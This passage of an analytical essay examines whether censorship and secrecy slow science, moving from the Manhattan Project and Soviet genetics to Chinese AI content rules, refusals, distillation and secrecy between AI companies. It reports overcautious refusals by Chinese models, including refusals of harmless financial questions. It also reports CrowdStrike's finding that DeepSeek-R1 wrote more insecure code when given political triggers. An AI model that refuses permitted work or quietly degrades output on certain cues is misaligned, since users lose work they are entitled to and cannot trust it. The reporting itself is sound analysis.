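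The contrast rules out the strict version of Deutsch's argument, since physicists who could not criticise their government could still criticise one another's physics. But it doesn't show that the dictatorship was harmless to physics, because the state gave physicists far more money than it gave most scientists, and nobody knows what Landau and Korolev would have done with the years they spent in prison.

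### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of fast research in secret. Its main laboratory, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided it into compartments and wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. He thought this improved efficiency as well as security, because it kept people focused on their own work.

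Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, disagreed. After the war he told Congress that the compartments had delayed the bomb by more than a year, because they had kept scientists from realising sooner that they could produce enough of the right kind of uranium. Szilard had quarrelled with Groves throughout the war, and nobody can know how long the project would have taken without compartments.

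Szilard supported keeping secrets from the enemy. Before the project began, he had urged physicists in several countries to stop publishing on chain reactions. In 1940 he and Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. The missing measurement may have been one reason German physicists instead chose heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

Los Alamos itself was more open than Groves had wanted. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there should be able to discuss the whole problem, and he held regular meetings for this. Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers doing calculations there had finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the work was for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine problems in three months. Feynman's group also improved its methods, so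 knowing the purpose doesn't explain all of the ninefold speed-up. The project had thousands of scientists and engineers, almost unlimited money and a good deal of internal discussion, so its success is poor evidence that scientists work well without open discussion.

### What decides how much is lost

Restrictions do the most harm when they cover what researchers need for their work. Pisa's inquisitor could have Gesner's name removed from his book and leave the descriptions of animals intact, whereas Lysenko's supporters had to remove the central idea of genetics. Political censorship can leave technical work largely alone, as it did for Soviet physicists and mostly does for Chinese AI companies.

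A field is also safer from censorship if the government needs correct answers and experiments provide clear ones quickly. Stalin wanted a bomb, and physicists could not have built a working one from a false theory. Bad harvests were evidence against Lysenko's theories, but he could blame them on the weather, saboteurs or farmers who had not followed his instructions.

Censorship also does less harm when people and ideas can go elsewhere. Viviani had offers from two foreign kings, and Chinese economists with foreign co-authors lost less when Google left China. Soviet geneticists in 1948 could not emigrate and had no rival institution to join, though some found refuge in physics institutes, which the government was reluctant to disturb.

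Censorship in one country would delay a worldwide event such as a singularity by less than it slows that country's own research. Suppose a field's output falls permanently by 28 per cent, as it did at first for the Chinese economists, and discoveries fall in proportion. If this happened worldwide, ten years' worth of discoveries would take nearly fourteen years. If it happened only in a country that does a fifth of the world's research in that field, world output would fall by less than 6 per cent, and the same discoveries would take about ten years and seven months. The delay would be longer if the censored country had most of the best researchers, and shorter if they emigrated or foreign rivals made the same discoveries.

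Restrictions probably slow research least when researchers already know what they are trying to build. By 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos knew that a chain reaction was possible and roughly what a bomb required, so Groves could divide much of the remaining work into separate jobs. Nobody could have organised Torricelli's work on atmospheric pressure that way as a step towards the steam engine, because he had no idea it would lead to one.

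## Whether censorship and secrecy slow or speed up AI

AI companies know roughly what they are trying to build, and they can often find out within days whether a new method works. Governments also badly want the technology. The history of other sciences therefore suggests that censorship should harm AI less than it harmed Soviet genetics, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this. China's content rules make its models refuse some political requests but seem to do little harm to their coding and research abilities, which a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would need most. Secrecy between companies probably matters more, because it keeps useful methods from rivals.

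### What Chinese models refuse

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could threaten state power or national unity. Companies must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. As with social media, the government largely leaves companies to turn these rules into working filters.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by changing one political detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the gathering was to be peaceful and in support of the government. Human censors in China seem to follow a similar rule. They often tolerate harsh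 criticism but remove posts that could bring people together.

The models went further than that rule and also refused some criticism that would not lead people to organise. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason is commercial, since a company can get into trouble for an answer it should have blocked but seldom for blocking too much, which makes a crude filter safer than a precise one. They can't say how much of this behaviour comes from regulation, because Chinese models also differ from American ones in their training data and design.

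### What the refusals cost in ability

Refusals rarely interfere with ordinary work. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked twenty models 2,967 questions each about companies' annual reports. The eight Chinese models refused 18 of their 23,736 questions, or 0.08 per cent, and the other models refused none. Fifteen of the refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which each refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned distiller whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another Chinese model refused when asked about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong.

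The true refusal rate is probably higher. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 20 questions when Spörer used Moonshot's own service, including six about Nintendo for no apparent reason. It answered all 20 through another company's service, and Spörer counted those answers. Counting the refusals would double the overall rate to 0.16 per cent. Either way, the filters did not stop Kimi from coming third of the twenty models, with 83.5 per cent of its answers correct, slightly above the human annotators' 82.8 per cent but below the 88.4 per cent of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

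Users can sometimes avoid a filter by connecting in a different way, but this doesn't remove a restriction trained into the model's weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 with no outside filter. Normally, 19 per cent of the programs it wrote had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. In some of these cases, it planned the program in detail before refusing to write it.

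CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended to make the code worse. It tentatively suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that these associations affected unrelated work.

Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike, which sells security software, picked its most striking result, because the company gives the exact rate for only one very specific scenario. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of added phrases, with 250 answers for each. Chance alone could push the worst of these to about 25 per cent, so the Tibet figure may overstate the effect. But chance can't explain a 45 per cent refusal rate when Western models almost always wrote the code.

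Neither study suggests that censorship hinders AI research much. Most of the problems came from politically sensitive words, which seldom appear in a request to make a training run faster. A company's own researchers can also work with a version that has no outside filter.

Western companies train their models to refuse requests too, such as requests for help with weapons. This seems to do little harm to test scores. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent on a set of exams before the training stage that included safety training, and 74.0 per cent after it. But exams are a poor guide to how much refusals hinder today's agents, because an agent that refuses one step of a long project can hold up the rest.

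### Andreessen's objection to guardrails

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked such limits in a manifesto in June 2023. Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, describes the manifesto as a call for much faster development of AI. Andreessen expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and accused a small group of "partisan social engineers" of trying to impose their views on it. He accepted that any platform has to restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, but he thought that even a ban on terrible content would lead to wider bans, because outside groups would keep demanding them.

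If censorship means suppression by an authority, a company that chooses to limit its own model isn't censoring it. The limits can become censorship if a government requires them, as China's does. The Chinese models' broad refusals give Andreessen's slippery-slope argument some support, since companies there went further than the state's own censors tend to. But Gordon notes that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far.

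The idea that guardrails hold back the technology has much less support. In the three and a half years since the manifesto, companies have kept their guardrails and their models have improved enormously. Progress might have been faster without them, but nobody has measured a large loss. Andreessen's worry about who will control what AI says could be right even if guardrails don't slow progress or make models less capable.

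### Whether censors starve their own systems

Censorship might also weaken the AI that governments use to enforce it. Such a system learns to recognise dissent from examples, and the more censorship frightens people out of criticising the government, the fewer examples there are.

The reply is that a government doesn't need many examples to train a censorship system. If 100,000 people in a country of 1.4 billion speak out on a subject, their posts may be enough, and the government can reuse them for years. Human censors can find what the system misses and add it to the training data.

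The reply is convincing for familiar subjects but less so for new ones, because people invent code words that old examples don't contain. Language models, at least, don't seem to lack examples. Liu and colleagues report that models can distinguish criticism from attempts to organise people, even when they refuse to help with either.

The argument is about how well a government can police speech. Censors have little reason to remove mathematics or computer code from a model's training data, so a shortage of political dissent in that data would hardly affect the model's ability to do AI research.

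### A few months behind the frontier

Chinese companies are not far behind in AI, which suggests that content rules have not seriously damaged their research. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the leading open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index.

The gap is wider on some other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably more reliable, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

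Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, looks even stronger on the tests Moonshot published. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Companies prefer to publish tests on which their models do well.

A shortage of chips, rather than censorship, could explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, combined. A company with so much less computing power would probably be months behind under any political system.

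The size of the gap is also limited evidence about the pace of Chinese research, because a follower can keep up by copying even if it discovers little itself. If Chinese progress were 28 per cent slower than American progress, the gap would grow by more than three months every year, so a steady gap suggests that both countries are advancing at the same rate. Censorship could still be reducing the number of original Chinese discoveries without affecting the benchmark scores.

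### How long blocked information might delay a milestone

Chinese economists' output fell by 28 per cent after Google's search engine left the mainland in 2010. Scientists in other fields had relied on Google too. Hussinger and Palladini cite a survey, taken just before it left, in which more than 80 per cent of almost 800 Chinese researchers used it to find academic papers. Baidu, the main Chinese alternative, ranked results in Chinese above foreign ones.

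Suppose an AI milestone, such as an SAR, is two years away at the present pace. If blocked information cut the overall rate of progress by 28 per cent, reaching the milestone would take 2/0.72, or about 2.8 years.

But blocking a website doesn't reduce the number of chips available for experiments. If labour and experiment compute count equally, as in Cotra's simplest calculation, and only labour falls by 28 per cent, algorithms improve at 0.72^0.5, or about 85 per cent, of their old rate. The milestone then takes about 2.4 years instead of two. This assumes that all progress comes from better algorithms. If half of it comes from larger training runs, which continue as before, the delay is only about two months.

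| What falls by 28 per cent | Remaining pace of AI progress | Time to a milestone two years away |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rate of progress | 72% | 2.8 years |
| Research labour, if all progress comes from algorithms | 85% | 2.4 years |
| Research labour, if half of progress comes from larger training runs | 92% | 2.2 years |

The 28 per cent may not apply to AI. Hussinger and Palladini chose economics partly because economists don't need expensive equipment and publish almost everything in journals. Access to papers is therefore one of an economist's main needs. An AI researcher who is already waiting for chips may lose little by spending longer searching for papers. AI researchers also post much of their work online for free, often with the code, and a downloaded language model already contains much of what foreign scientists have published. The economists' losses were also counted in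 papers and citations, which don't directly measure progress.

The figure could also be too low. The economists whose work had the most impact lost 39.5 per cent of their output. If AI progress depends on a few outstanding researchers, and they lose a similar share, the 2.8 years in the first row becomes 3.3.

All of these delay the censored country's own progress. The companies closest to an SAR are American, and China's firewall doesn't affect what they can read. The firewall could delay the first SAR only by depriving them of Chinese discoveries they would otherwise have used, or by holding back a Chinese company that would have reached it first.

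### Police demand for face recognition

Repressive governments can also speed up AI by buying it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies. They matched 28,023 contracts from police and other security agencies with news reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and with the official register of new software.

Police bought more face recognition in the three months after local unrest, and it seems to have reduced later unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that tends to bring people out to protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. They used weather because police buy face recognition where they expect trouble, which would make a simple comparison of places with and without it misleading.

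They then followed companies before and after their first security contract from a place with recent unrest. Within two years, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Companies developed more software for both government and commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

Before the contracts, these companies had not been increasing their software output any faster than others, which suggests that the police did not simply pick companies that were about to do well. Security contracts also led to more new software than contracts from other public bodies in the same places, such as hospitals and schools. Companies without contracts produced no less, so the winners did not seem to gain at their rivals' expense.

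One likely reason is the data that suppliers get from government projects. A police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. A supplier can use what it learns and earns from such a project to improve the products it sells to other customers.

This is good evidence that an industry can thrive by serving a repressive state, but weaker evidence that repression brings a singularity closer. The study counts new products and major upgrades, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most are small inventions. Security contracts from calm places also led to more commercial software. The companies benefited from having the state as a customer, and unrest mattered because it made the state buy more. Democracies can do the same, as when American military funding helped create the internet. Pictures of 30 million faces would also do little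 to help an AI that has to design training methods.

Face recognition may also speed up AI indirectly. If it makes protest harder, it also hinders protests against AI, such as those by people who fear for their jobs. The study didn't examine whether this has led any government to develop AI faster.

### Secrecy between AI companies

AI companies used to publish much more of their research. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the first GPT a year later. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training method secret, citing competition and safety.

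Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment of the company. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on it, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

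Anthropic's explanation fits two motives equally well. The company may want to stay ahead of its rivals, or it may want to avoid publishing a way to speed up AI development because it has called for the whole industry to slow down.

Whether secrecy slows the leaders as well as the followers depends on how often companies make the same discoveries. Suppose three leading companies each make ten important discoveries a year. If all three make the same four and the other six are unique to each company, sharing everything would give each company 22 discoveries, so secrecy would deprive even the leader of more than half of them. If eight of the ten are the same, sharing would give each company only 14. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to reality. Sharing everything would also weaken the incentive to pay for research, because rivals would get the results for free.

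A study of trade restrictions suggests that leaders also lose some innovation when they cut off rivals. *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) finds that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents at the Chinese companies they targeted, mainly because those companies worked less with American inventors. Patenting in the sanctioned technologies also fell at American companies with Chinese collaborators. But rival AI companies seldom collaborate, so they have less to lose from secrecy.

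Secrets in AI also tend not to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model and hid most of the reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining how the model was trained. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, which was probably much of what its rivals needed to know.

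Rivals can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Leading companies forbid competitors to distill their models and try to block the accounts of those who do. These curbs mostly slow followers, because a company that relies on copying has trouble overtaking the one it copies. Epoch AI asks whether distillation and talent can make up for Chinese companies' shortage of computing power. If they have, effective curbs on distillation would leave those companies further behind the leaders.

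Distillation can copy a model's restrictions as well as its abilities. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model distilled from R1 often had stronger biases than the original. A developer outside China can therefore end up with a model that has Chinese political restrictions, even if no Chinese official asked for them.

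Slower followers could also change how fast the leaders move. Amodei's main reason for not stopping alone is that rivals would catch up within months. If secrecy makes catching up take longer, a careful leader can delay longer without losing its lead, but a reckless one can use the extra profit to go faster.

Secrecy may also hasten a singularity by hiding evidence that would make people want to slow down. In its August report, Anthropic was more confident in public than in private that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, it privately estimated a speedup of just under two times and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public learned this only when METR published its review in November. If an SAR does arrive in 2027, those three months were a substantial part of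 the time governments had left to respond.
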